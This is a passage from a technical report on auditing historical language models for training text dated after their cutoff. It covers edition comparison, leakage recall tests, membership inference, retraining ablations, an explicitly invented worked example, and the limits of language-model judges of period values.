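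The essay's words could date from 1840, so evidence of its age has to come from elsewhere, such as another copy of the book, the page layout, the style over a longer passage, or a reader who checks where the essay came from.

### Checks that could find later judgements

**Comparing editions.** An auditor can align two copies of a work line by line and look for passages found only in the later one. Comparison with an 1840 copy of the sermon would reveal the 1955 essay. Textual scholars have long compared editions this way, and software can do the alignment, but no developer of a historical model seems to have reported using this method to find leaks.

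Kocur's deduplication comes closest to this comparison, but it relies on exact runs of five words, and two editions of one work in different spelling share few of these. Scanning errors reduce the overlap further. Even in the passages that Kocur could correct by hand, 4.71% of the words were wrong. If errors fall independently, about 79% of five-word runs would be intact in one scan, and 62% would be intact in both of two scans. Two scans of an identical text would then have a similarity of only about 0.45, far below the duplicate threshold. An alignment program therefore has to tolerate small differences in spelling and report only long insertions or replaced words. It also needs an early copy to compare against, which a new translation doesn't have.

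Software could use page layout to separate editorial apparatus from the main text, since footnotes usually sit at the bottom of the page in smaller type and introductions often have Roman page numbers. Developers have tried only simple versions of this. Kocur cut scanning notices from the start of files and 936 lines of publication details from the Wolne Lektury texts. The labelling has to happen while the page images are still available, because transcription often destroys the layout. Page position also doesn't show when a text was written, so the auditor still has to find out whether an introduction is from 1890 or 1955.

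**Dating passages by style.** Researchers have tested style-based dating on texts of known date. *RetroC*, a benchmark for programs that date Polish texts, includes simple methods based on the years a text mentions, spelling reforms and people's birth years. A program trained on dated examples did best. Talkie's classifier applies the idea to whole documents, but no published audit of a historical model's corpus seems to have applied it passage by passage. The method suits long introductions written many decades after the cutoff, but it is much less suitable for two-sentence footnotes or for telling 1910 from 1920.

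**Reading samples on chosen moral subjects.** An auditor could pick a subject such as votes for women, collect every passage that mentions it, and have historians date a random sample. Kocur's last reading shows that a person can find what the rules miss, but Kocur chose documents by their dates and spelling. No one appears to have tried choosing them by moral subject. This method is efficient because a tiny amount of later text in the corpus can be a large share of the text on one subject. If 300 random passages on women's suffrage include none from after the cutoff, later text makes up less than about 1% of the passages on that subject, whatever its share of the whole corpus.

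The readers should remove a passage only when they have evidence of its date. If they remove whatever sounds too enlightened, they will remove genuine period writing such as Wollstonecraft's. Leaving the reading to present-day language models would also be unwise. Kocur had five of them classify 301 passages generated by the Polish models as prejudiced or not, using the same written criterion, and the share classified as prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. Rewording the criterion changed each model's share by at most 1.7 percentage points, so most of the disagreement came from the models themselves. Judging a passage's date is a different task, but these results give little reason to trust such models with moral passages unless someone checks them against human readers.

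A developer could also test any of these checks by adding modern text to a copy of the corpus and counting how much of it the audit finds. For example, they could add 50 modern introductions about slavery and 50 about farming. If the audit found fewer of the introductions about slavery, that would be direct evidence that it is worse at catching later judgements than later facts.

### What a builder should publish

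Outsiders can check an audit only if they can see what it removed. Kocur published the exclusion rule, the complete lists of excluded documents and the review list of doubtful documents that stayed in. The excluded documents matter as much as the corpus because a historian would search them for period dissent that the rules deleted by mistake. Anyone who suspects that the "copyright" rule removed emigrant literature can look through the 900 documents excluded for copyright notices.

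Kocur also recorded a digital fingerprint of every file before the audit and of the final training data. This lets others confirm that the published corpus is the one the models were trained on, which can be hard when a project cleans its text several times. The release includes a table of each document's source, year, place and basis in copyright law, with the translator's name for the Wolne Lektury texts. A developer who isn't allowed to republish the texts can still publish such a table, since identifiers and dates are facts that anyone may share.

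Luo and colleagues released TypewriterLM's corpus with the model. Levine and colleagues released talkie without its training text, though Nick Levine promised to publish more about the corpus and to try to share either the data or scripts that would reproduce it. Experience with modern models suggests that such a release would be useful. Ai2, which develops the open Olmo models, describes how outside researchers used Olmo's public corpus to find out which versions of a document had entered its training. The same check could show whether a historical model learned from a first edition or from an annotated reissue.

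The models are said to have learned from pre-1918 text, a claim Kocur asks readers to understand as "bounded by source metadata, audited by content and provenance, with a known residue". Corpus builders should report how they measured this residue of later text, which sources the figure covers, and whether it is a minimum, a maximum or an estimate from a sample. For research on values, they should also give figures for particular subjects, such as how many passages on slavery or women's suffrage someone dated by hand and how many of those dated from after the cutoff.

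## How can a trained model be tested for knowledge from after its cutoff?

A corpus audit always leaves some doubt, and outsiders can't audit talkie's corpus because its makers haven't released it, so they can only test the finished model. Researchers either measure how well a model predicts text about events after its cutoff or ask it about those events.

### Surprise at later events

Luo and colleagues took the 2,344 events in their test set, HISTORY-EVENT, from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. They asked each model what it thought about an event, then measured how well it predicted the event's description and year. Their measure is again bits per byte. Software usually reports surprise in nats, which use natural logarithms, so the formula divides by $\ln 2$ to convert them to bits:

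$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{surprise in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

Suppose a description and its year take up 60 bytes. If the model's total loss on them is 47.3 nats, the result is $47.3 / (0.693 \times 60)$, or 1.14 bits per byte. If the loss is 66.8 nats, the result is 1.61. A gap of only 0.47 bits per byte means that the model gives the text with the higher loss a probability about 290 million times lower.

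These figures are close to talkie's averages. Its base model scored 1.138 on events from before its cutoff and 1.605 on later ones, a ratio of 1.41. Luo and colleagues found higher scores on later events for every historical model they tested.

The ratio alone is weak evidence for or against leakage. Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff, has almost the same ratio at its own cutoff, 1.42, and only 38 events in the set are late enough to count towards its second average. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio, 1.19, but this isn't a sign of leakage, because the model was bad at predicting events both before its cutoff, where it scored 1.650, and after it.

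Comparing models over the same years is more useful. Llama's average for each decade stays roughly flat from before 1930 to after it and falls slightly for recent decades, while talkie's climbs. The later descriptions are therefore not inherently harder to predict, and talkie's rise probably reflects events missing from its training text.

A few leaks can still leave the average almost unchanged. If talkie had learned 1% of the later events as well as the earlier ones, its later average would fall by less than 0.005. A model can therefore have a clear rise at its cutoff and still name Roosevelt as president in 1936.

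### Asking what happened

To look for individual leaks, Luo and colleagues turned the events into questions. They dropped 196 descriptions that contained a year, since a model could copy it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, answered the other 2,148 questions, and the researchers kept the 1,744 for which it gave the right year and showed that it knew the event. They put these questions to the historical models, and Gemini scored the answers.

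Under the strict criterion, a correct answer must give the right year and some correct information that the question didn't supply. The relaxed criterion doesn't require the year. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff counts as leakage.

| Model | Strict recall before cutoff | Relaxed recall before cutoff | Strict leakage after cutoff | Relaxed leakage after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
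| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Tuning raised talkie's strict recall about twelvefold. Testing only the base model would therefore miss much of what it has learned.

Talkie's relaxed leakage also rose with tuning, from about three answers to nine. Tuning may have brought out later facts that the base model had already learned, as it did with earlier facts. Claude was involved in the tuning and could also have supplied a few. Six extra answers are too few to tell these explanations apart, and the increase could be chance.

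The strict score of zero for talkie also depends on which run the researchers counted. In a previous run, the tuned model correctly answered that the New Deal began in 1933. Asking each question several times would catch more such leaks.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that using Gemini to choose the questions favours events that a modern model has learned about. This bias is tolerable when looking for leaks, because later texts probably mention famous events most. But it makes the test less suitable for detecting a leaked local history or specialised journal.

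### What zero hits can exclude

Talkie had zero strict hits on 1,025 questions about later events. By the same $3/n$ rule as for a sample of clean documents, its true rate of strict hits is below about $3/1{,}025$, or 0.29%, with 95% confidence.

However, this is a limit on correct answers, and a model can't recall every event it has read about. A model that recalls few old events will also reveal few leaked ones. Suppose that a model recalls leaked events as readily as old ones, at a rate $r$. With $n$ questions and no hits, the largest share of later events that could have leaked is about

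$$\frac{3}{n \times r}$$

The table applies this to the models that had no strict hits.

| Model | Strict recall before cutoff | Questions about later events | Share of later events that could have leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, tuned | 34.5% | 1,025 | Up to 0.8% |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 5.6% | 1,246 | Up to 4% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller tuning set | 3.6% | 1,168 | Up to 7% |
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 1,025 | Up to 10% |
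| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 1,168 | Up to 29% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2% | 1,252 | All of them |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 1,350 | All of them |

All seven models have the same leakage score, but the strength of the evidence behind it varies widely. The result for the tuned talkie rules out leakage of more than about nine of the 1,025 events, while the result for the two smallest models does not rule out any amount of leakage.

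Even these limits are probably too optimistic. Many books in a corpus may describe the Battle of Waterloo, but a leaked event may appear in only one or two, so a model should recall it less readily. Leaks also come in clusters, because one misdated history can cover dozens of events, but the formula treats each event separately.

### Words from before and after the cutoff

A weak model may be unable to answer questions but still assign some words a lower probability than others. Kocur used this to test the Polish models. He wrote short sentences in a period style, each ending in a particular term, and measured the bits per byte of that term. Fourteen terms belonged to the period and fourteen came from after 1918. For example, one sentence describes an aeroplane flying over a city, and another describes a new computer standing on a desk.

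Some terms might be hard for any Polish model to predict, so Kocur also scored two modern base models, Bielik and papuGaPT2, on the same sentences. Bielik is much larger than his models, and papuGaPT2 has 124 million parameters.

| Model | Period terms | Later terms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX, 349 million parameters | 0.886 | 3.947 | 3.061 |
| Bielik | 1.390 | 1.263 | −0.127 |
| papuGaPT2 | 1.502 | 1.222 | −0.280 |

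The era contrast is the difference between two models' gaps. For the largest Polish model and Bielik, it is 3.188 bits per byte, with a 95% interval from 2.56 to 3.81. The historical model was better than both modern models on period terms and much worse on later ones. If it were simply a weaker model, it should have been worse on both kinds of terms. Size doesn't explain the contrast either, since the 107-million-parameter model had a similar contrast of 3.411 with papuGaPT2.

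But the later terms came from the same list that Kocur had used to clean the corpus. He had deleted every document containing "Hitler", for example, so the model was bound to assign that name a low probability. The result therefore partly measured how thoroughly the filter had removed its own search terms. A leaked book that never mentioned Hitler could have stayed in the corpus without this test detecting it.

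Kocur repeated the test with fourteen later terms that the filter had never used, including penicillin, radar, helicopter and supermarket. Documents containing these words could have passed the filter, but the words were still about as hard for the largest model to predict as the first set. Its score on later terms was 3.997 bits per byte, compared with 3.947 before, and its gap was 3.110. Kocur scored only his own models this time, not Bielik.

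The average also covers very different terms. The Polish abbreviation NKWD, for the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17 bits per byte, while the phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. A low score on such a phrase is therefore not evidence of leakage, and a moral claim made of ordinary words would probably score low for the same reason.

Kocur also gave the models eight prompts whose natural endings are facts from after 1918. The largest model's loss on the correct endings was 2.58 bits per byte, against 0.19 for Bielik. When it wrote its own endings, it substituted events from its period. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It also wrote that Poland joined the European Union in 1669, apparently treating the union as a dynastic one.

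Counting modern words in free writing is less informative. The largest Polish model wrote none of the filter's modern markers in 64 passages, but Bielik, a modern model, also wrote none in 64 passages when Kocur told it to continue a newspaper from 1905.

### What a model without the knowledge would score

A model can also guess a correct answer. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models with cutoffs at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. Such models are called chronologically consistent because each is trained only on text available by its cutoff. Economists need them to test forecasting methods on past data, because another model's training text may already include what happened next.

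An earlier draft of *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* describes a leakage test in which each model had to fill in the president's name missing from a sentence about an election and the following inauguration. No model correctly named a president whose first term began after its cutoff. The model with a 2020 cutoff did name Donald Trump as the winner in 2024. It could not have read the result, and may just have favoured a recent president.

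The test also depends on how well the model recalls events from before its cutoff. The 1999 model named Roosevelt as the winner of the 1992 election, which Bill Clinton won. Its failure to name George W. Bush for 2000 is therefore little evidence that its corpus contains no text from after the cutoff.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, studied such guesses more thoroughly. They gave models only the date of each of 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024 and asked whether the US economy had grown at an annual rate above or below 2%. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen fast quarter a higher score for growth above 2% than a randomly chosen slow one. An AUC of 0.5 is usually considered chance.

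Their comparison models came mainly from the series by He and colleagues. For each quarter, they could use the version whose training had ended before anyone published the result. They call this version "gated".

| Model | Outcomes it could have read about | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gated ChronoGPT | None | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 cutoff | 47 of 100 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | 99 of 100 | 0.64 |
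| Seven modern open models | Most | 0.66 to 0.83 |

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that models whose training data could not contain the answer can reach an AUC of about 0.64 from assumptions about dates and eras. A model might associate some years with prosperity or favor the word "fourth". The evidence for the exact figure is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the 2011 model's training data could have included almost half of the outcomes. On the 53 outcomes it could not have included, the model's AUC was 0.59, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.73.

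The researchers got an even more misleading score when they gave models a date on which the Federal Reserve had changed its interest-rate target and asked whether the target went up or down. Gated versions of DatedGPT, a second series of models with yearly cutoffs, scored 0.79 on 31 changes they could not have read about. The researchers don't know what produced this score and draw no conclusion from the question. Without the gated models, they could easily have taken a similar score from a modern model as evidence that it remembered the changes.

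On the growth question, six of the seven modern models beat the gated ChronoGPT after a correction for multiple comparisons, so they had probably memorized which years had strong growth. None clearly beat the 2024 version of ChronoGPT after the same correction. Comparisons of each small model's results on outcomes from before and after its cutoff were also inconclusive, with differences in AUC from −0.19 to +0.12.

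The researchers also did not detect any benefit from this memory in actual forecasts. They used the models' readings of Federal Reserve documents to estimate current economic growth. Models whose training data could have included the outcomes had forecast errors between 0.9% larger and 3.4% smaller than those of the gated model. The test could reliably detect only improvements of at least about 9 to 13%. A model can therefore have later knowledge whose effect on a particular task is too small to measure.

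The baseline for a leakage test should be the score of a comparable model that had no access to the answers, on the same questions. For example, a clean model with a 1913 cutoff might correctly give George as the name of Britain's king in 1935, because George V was already on the throne in 1913. An auditor would be wrong to treat that answer as a leak.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) provides tuned comparison models, the earliest trained and tuned only on text available up to 1999. None of them can serve as a baseline for talkie, whose cutoff is 1930. The 1913 model in the Ranke-4B family has a closer cutoff, but its corpus would also have to be free of later text, and old books are much harder to date than recent news. Another option is to ask about events that happened after the historical model was released. No text about those events can have leaked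 into its training data, so any correct answers must be guesses.

### Testing for a particular document

Sometimes an auditor suspects that one document, such as the 1955 essay on equality, was in the training data. Membership inference tries to determine this from the model's predictions. One common method, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the tokens that the model found least likely:

$$\text{Min-K\%} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \ln p_i$$

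Arunkumar and colleagues set $E$ to the least likely 20% of the tokens. A model should assign very low probability to fewer tokens in a text it was trained on, so such a text should score higher.

Researchers tested the method on OLMo-2, a modern model with a searchable training corpus. For each Federal Reserve document, they searched the corpus for up to three 14-word passages that did not appear in any earlier Federal Reserve document. The search showed which documents' wording OLMo-2 could have been trained on.

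Min-K% could not identify which Federal Reserve documents the corpus contained. Among documents of the same type and year, its AUC was 0.54, which is compatible with chance. It had seemed able to detect exposure because it sorted documents by era and type. It distinguished the Fed's short statements from its longer minutes fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, and the corpus contained nearly all the statements up to 2022 but fewer than half of the minutes.

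A document's era can make its familiarity score misleading. With the ChronoGPT models, a simpler score, the average log-probability of all tokens, usually made documents from before a model's cutoff look less familiar than later ones. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute this to changes in the Federal Reserve's language.

Historical models would have the same problem on a larger scale. Talkie would probably predict an introduction from 1955 less accurately than a sermon from 1840, whether or not the introduction was in its training data. The auditor should compare the suspect introduction only with others from the 1950s on the same subject that certainly weren't in the corpus. The OLMo-2 result suggests that even this may fail for a text that appeared only once or twice in training.

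### Estimating where a model's knowledge ends

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that the cutoff a developer reports may not match what a model has learned. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's versions a model predicted best. They call that month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of its Wikipedia copy. But the RedPajama models best predicted 2019 versions of Wikipedia articles, though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that recent web crawls contained many old copies of articles and that deduplication had missed near-identical ones. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a later benchmark for finding cutoffs, also warns that a single declared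 cutoff is hard to interpret.

The modern models tested in *Dated Data* often have older knowledge than their cutoffs suggest. The concern with historical models is newer knowledge, but the same method could be useful for books that exist in several editions. An auditor could give a model passages from the 1920 and 1988 texts of *Doctor Dolittle* and see which it predicts better. If it predicts the 1988 wording better, that might suggest the later edition was in the corpus. But plainer wording may be easier to predict anyway, so the test also needs a comparison model trained on neither edition.

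### Tracing an answer to its source

When a model gives a leaked answer, an auditor can look for the source by searching the corpus for the answer's most distinctive names and dates, allowing for scanning errors. The auditor can then check the matching passages for signs of when they were written. Luo and colleagues matched two of TypewriterLM's answers to misdated serial volumes, but could not find a source for its statement that an international conference in Washington founded the International Labour Organization in 1919.

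The statement looks more like a garbled memory than a guess. The organization did hold its first conference in Washington in 1919, but the Treaty of Versailles had founded it a few months earlier. The source might use the spelling "Labor", give only an abbreviation or contain a scanning error in the name. The model may also have combined details from several documents.

Arunkumar and colleagues point out that a model may have read a passage in another form even if an exact search doesn't find it, and that a passage the search does find may be a quotation in a newspaper.

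### What a clean result says about values

If a model recalls events from before its cutoff well but none from after it, its corpus probably doesn't contain many misdated newspapers, yearbooks or general histories. The model would have learned later judgements as well as later facts from such texts, so this result makes them a less likely source of later values.

The result is much weaker evidence about introductions, footnotes and translations. An editor writing an introduction in 1955 could condemn slavery at length without mentioning any event on Wikipedia's timelines, and a model trained on that introduction would do no better on HISTORY-EVENT. An auditor would not detect the introduction by asking more questions about events.

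The Polish models, for example, assigned very low probabilities to words such as "radar" and showed no knowledge of the Berlin Wall. But their training text included the 90 documents from after the cutoff, mostly translations, that Kocur found in library records. None of his tests on the finished models had indicated that these documents were there.

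## How could one tell whether a value judgement came from leakage?

Leaked values are harder to test for than leaked knowledge of events, because questions about events have known answers that a program can check. Luo and colleagues point out in discussing TypewriterLM that, for values, someone has to elicit particular answers and judge them. No published study appears to have done this to look for leakage. At least two studies from 2026 collected moral or political judgements from historical models for other reasons, and a test for leaked values could draw on both.

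### How researchers have collected judgements

Yakura and colleagues turned twelve survey questions into unfinished sentences, on topics such as contraception, capital punishment, same-sex relations and women in high office. They had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete each sentence with a one-word judgement, then put that word into a second prompt that asked for a reason. They did this 25 times per topic, and the two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Talkie called it "justifiable" to hang a murderer and to spank a misbehaving child.

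So talkie clearly doesn't have a present-day outlook overall. But one of its verdicts could still come from leakage, and 25 answers are too few to measure how often it gives a minority view. A model that gives a dissenting answer 14% of the time could easily give it once or seven times in 25 tries.

Kocur looked for prejudice by having the largest Polish model continue 2,577 neutral passages that named no national, ethnic or religious group. The model named one anyway in 320 continuations, which Kocur then set out to judge. This method avoids leading questions, but it is no use for a view that the model rarely expresses unprompted.

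### Steps that need no new training

No single step can separate all the possible explanations for a dissenting answer, so it makes sense to start with the cheap ones.

An auditor can search the corpus for the value judgement and the arguments behind it. If every matching passage really dates from before the cutoff, leaked text is a less likely source. If nothing matches, both leaked text and dissent from the period are less likely sources. The search might take a historian a few days with a published corpus such as TypewriterLM's, but outsiders can't do it for talkie. The main risk is missing a relevant passage because it uses words nobody thought to search for or because scanning garbled the page.

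Asking a question in several wordings can rule out an answer that depends on one phrase, and repeating each wording can rule out noise. These checks take hours, and a stable answer can still come from a leak. Yakura and colleagues had to reword some of their sentences before talkie's completions made sense. For example, talkie completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as a sentence about childbirth until they added "deliberately". The auditor should choose the wordings beforehand, since anyone who keeps rephrasing a question will eventually get a dissenting answer.

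Asking the model what its key words mean also helps. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM to define nine words whose meanings had changed during industrialisation. It defined "train" as a row of cars behind a locomotive, but "matches" as the act of matching. Asking it to define "equality" or "self-government" could show that a reader has misunderstood an answer. However, the model may define one sense of a word and use another in its answer.

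Next, the auditor can check whether the model's reasons use concepts from after the cutoff. A 1913 model that objects to "sexism" has probably learned from later text, since the word dates from the 1960s. This check takes little effort and can provide strong evidence of a leak, but it can't rule one out, because most moral arguments need no new words. The check is also nearly useless on a model tuned like TypewriterLM, whose example answers contained only words from old passages. The stated reason may also have little to do with the verdict. When Yakura and colleagues ended their sentences with "because", talkie restated its verdict as the reason.

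A modern tone is much weaker evidence of leakage than a modern concept. Underwood and colleagues found that talkie tends to sound more modern than a random passage of nineteenth-century prose. They don't find this surprising, since publishers produced more books in the later decades and talkie's corpus probably contains more text from them.

### Comparing the base model with the tuned one

If the base model gives the dissenting answer about as often as the tuned model, tuning is probably not the source. The comparison takes only hours when both versions are public, as they are for talkie and TypewriterLM. Both models should get the same unfinished sentence to complete, because the base model may not answer a question.

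If a model makes modern value judgements more often after tuning, the judge or the example answers may have supplied a modern preference. Tuning may instead have brought out a preference the model had already learned from leaked text, as it brought out talkie's knowledge of events. An auditor could try to separate these causes with control questions. The tuner's values are the more likely cause if tuning moves the answers towards present-day opinion on many unrelated subjects, while leakage is more likely if it moves them only on subjects where the corpus contains later text.

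The auditor should also record which version of the model users get. Luo and colleagues plan to add guardrails to future public releases to reduce harmful output. These could be a sensible precaution, but they would also introduce present-day judgements that tests on the base model would not reveal.

### Removing suspect documents and retraining

The most direct test is to delete the suspect documents, retrain the model and repeat the question. If the value judgement becomes much rarer, the model depended on those documents. If it stays as common, they were not needed, although the corpus may still contain another copy or a similar text.

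Training normally takes about six operations per parameter per token. For TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, that is about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or very roughly 4,000 hours on one Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip. A serious test needs more than one such run with the documents and one without, because two models trained on the same text from different random starting points can give different answers.

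The Polish models are much cheaper to train. Kocur trained the largest for about $67 on one rented graphics card, so three runs with the 90 known later documents and three without would cost around $400. Kocur trained each model only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The comparison could also miss a real effect of the later documents, because a model with 349 million parameters may be too small to learn what a larger one would.

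Removing documents also leaves less text on their subject, which could change the model's answer regardless of what the documents said. As a control, the auditor should delete the same amount of undoubtedly old text on the subject in a separate run. Retraining shows only that an answer depends on certain documents. Someone still has to date them, since deleting Mill's nineteenth-century essays would also make the model support women's suffrage less often.

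### Adding a known amount of later text

An auditor can also work in the opposite direction and add modern passages on the subject to a cleaned corpus. This can rule out a suspected leak that is too small to explain the answer. Suppose that adding $d$ tokens raises the rate of the answer from $p_0$ to $p_d$. If the effect is roughly proportional to the amount, a suspected leak of $r$ tokens should raise it by about

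$$\frac{r}{d}\,(p_d - p_0)$$

For example, suppose 200,000 added tokens raise the rate by ten percentage points. If the effect is proportional to the number of tokens, a leak of 20,000 should explain about one point. But models can fail to learn from a text until it reaches a certain share of the corpus, so the auditor should test several amounts rather than assume the effect is proportional.

Adding the text can cost less than removing it. Kocur published a copy of each Polish model from just before the final tenth of training, so someone could add the text at that point and repeat only that tenth, for about $7 with the largest model. But text added this late may have an unusually strong effect, and leaked text is usually spread throughout training.

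The test questions should not closely resemble the added passages, or the model may just repeat them without having learned a general attitude. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) checked for this in six models by dropping the test items whose situations and replies were most similar to the training sentences, which reduced one set from 60 items to 39. The measured shift in belief hardly changed, going from 23.3 to 24.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. That makes simple repetition a less likely explanation, but these were modern models in the tuning stage, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to old books.

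### Comparing models with successive cutoffs

According to daily.dev's summary, the Ranke-4B models have cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, and the team intends to publish the models and their training data. Comparing these models with each other would largely avoid a problem with comparing talkie and GPT-5.5, which differ in size, style and training as well as cutoff.

If a dissenting answer is rare in the 1913 model and much more common in the 1929 model, the later model probably learned it from text from the intervening years. Neither a leak shared by all five models nor identical tuning could explain the rise. This comparison takes little work if the models are available, but otherwise requires five full training runs.

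A flat result is harder to interpret because a 1960 introduction filed under 1850 would probably enter all five corpora and raise the rate equally in each, and so would dissent printed in 1792. The comparison therefore works best on questions where published opinion changed a lot between 1913 and 1946. Even then, a rise may partly reflect a different mix of sources, for instance if the later corpora contain more newspapers.

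For comparison, the talkie release also includes a model with the same architecture and training budget but trained on present-day web text. If even that model seldom gives the modern answer to a question, the question is too hard for a model of this size or too badly worded to reveal a leak.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a model with a 1913 cutoff says that the law should not punish men for intimacy with other men, because "what grown men do in private is no business of the law". Such intimacy was a crime in Britain in 1913. The model also says that hanging murderers is wrong, because a court can make a mistake that nobody can undo. Researchers put both questions through all the steps. Each percentage in the table is the share of dissenting answers out of 200.

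| Step | Men's private conduct | Hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in the corpus that make the argument | 46, of which 31 are in introductions written after 1957 | 212, all from before 1913 |
| Tuned model, lowest and highest of six wordings | 24% and 37% | 9% and 52% |
| Later concepts in the reasons | "Consenting adults" in 11 of 62 | None in 70 |
| Base model | 14% | 22% |
| Tuned model, neutral wording | 31% | 35% |
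| Base model, retrained without the later passages | 3% | There were none to remove |
| Base model, retrained without the old passages that make the argument | 12% | 6% |
| Base model, retrained without other old text on the subject | 13% | 21% |
| Base model, after adding 200,000 tokens of modern argument | 13%, starting from the cleaned corpus | 24% |
| Base models with cutoffs of 1913 and 1946 | 14% and 15% | 22% and 23% |

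The answer about private conduct comes mostly from leaked text. "Consenting adults" is the language of the Wolfenden Report, which recommended changing the British law in 1957. Removing the later introductions cuts the rate of this answer from 14% to 3%, while removing old text makes little difference. The answer returns when other modern text is added to the cleaned corpus. The 15 older passages may account for the remaining 3%.

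Tuning raised the original model's rate from 14% to 31%. Suppose the researchers also tune the cleaned model in the same way, and its rate rises from 3% to 8%. In both cases tuning multiplies the odds of the answer by about 2.8, which suggests that it amplified a tendency already learned from the corpus. Most of that tendency in the original model came from leaked text. Without the cleaned model for comparison, a researcher might have attributed the answer to the modern judge.

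The answer about hanging seems to come from period dissent. How often the model gives it depends heavily on the question's wording, but even the least favourable wording produces it 9% of the time. Removing the old passages that argue against hanging cuts the base model's rate from 22% to 6%. Parliament had debated abolition in the 1840s and again in 1868, so a British corpus would contain the argument many times. Adding 200,000 tokens of modern text barely changes the rate, so a small leak that the search missed would probably not matter much either. The rate barely changes across successive cutoffs in either case, so comparing cutoffs alone could not have distinguished the leak from the dissent.

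Real results would be harder to interpret, because with 200 answers chance alone can move a rate of 35% by six or seven points, and someone has to decide which answers count as dissenting.

### Unreliable judges

Kocur hand-checked 32 of the 320 continuations that named a group, reading them in random order and applying a written definition of prejudice. Three (9%) were prejudiced, but with so few readings the true share could plausibly be from about 3% to 24%.

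Using language models as judges would have provided far more readings, but the five that Kocur tried disagreed by a factor of 6.3 about how common prejudice was. Kocur also compared them with the hand readings on the 27 continuations that both had judged. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters here because Kocur had judged only three of the 27 items prejudiced. A judge that called nothing prejudiced would agree with Kocur on 24 of the 27, or 89%, but would have a kappa of 0.

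The five models had kappa scores between 0.07 and 0.47, but these are rough because changing one verdict can move kappa by more than 0.1. After Kocur explained how to treat passages that broke off early, the four models given the revised instructions returned 27 "unclear" verdicts, down from 101, but they still disagreed about prejudice.

A modern judge can misread period values because the connotations of words have changed. W. E. B. Du Bois, one of the period's leading opponents of racism, titled his 1899 study of Black life *The Philadelphia Negro*. A judge that takes "Negro" as a sign of contempt would misread him. Kocur also rejects ready-made tests of bias, because they are written in present-day language and cover present-day stereotypes.

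Politeness causes the opposite mistake. In 1912 the Irish MP Hugh Law told the House of Commons that "when Irish women ask for the vote, I will not deny it", but he also argued that too few were asking and that Irish self-government had to come first. Khursheed and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 classed the speech as mixed, while the human readers took its friendly remarks for appeasement and classed it as opposed to women's suffrage. A historical model that had learned Law's manner could easily be classed as dissenting when it was not.

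A judge's errors matter less when they affect every model equally. If a judge misses half of all dissenting answers, it will report rates of 7% and 1.5% where the true rates are 14% and 3%, and the effect of removing the leak will still be obvious. But the errors may differ between a base model and a tuned one. Tuning can make answers more courteous, and a judge that mistakes courtesy for sympathy would count this as a change in values.

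Giving judges a smaller task also helps. The unfinished sentences that Yakura and colleagues used put the verdict and the reason in separate places, so a judge can mark the verdict without interpreting a whole paragraph. An auditor could mix in real passages from before and after the cutoff, hide their dates, and see whether a judge tends to misread the old ones in a particular direction. Specialists in the period should read at least a sample of the answers, and the auditor should publish their disagreements.

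### Can cleaning remove too much?

Deleting passages because they sound too modern also deletes period dissent, and it can distort a corpus more than the leaks did.

Suppose a corpus has 400 passages on some moral question. Of these, 300 defend the usual view, 80 are genuine dissent from the period and 20 are leaked modern criticism. A judge told to remove whatever sounds too modern removes 18 of the 20 leaked passages, but also 32 of the 80 genuine dissenting passages.

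| Version of the corpus | Passages | Share that dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Period text only | 380 | 21% |
| Before cleaning | 400 | 25% |
| After cleaning by opinion | 350 | 14% |

Cleaning has removed nearly all the leaked text, but the corpus now misrepresents the period more than it did before. The uncleaned corpus would have given a historian a better estimate of how common dissent was.

Removing passages only on evidence of their date avoids this. Without such evidence, the developer can train one model with the doubtful passages and another without them. If both give the same answer, the doubtful passages don't affect it. This requires twice as much training, and it may be inconclusive on subjects where most of the dissent appeared in undated pamphlets, because the two models may then give completely different answers.

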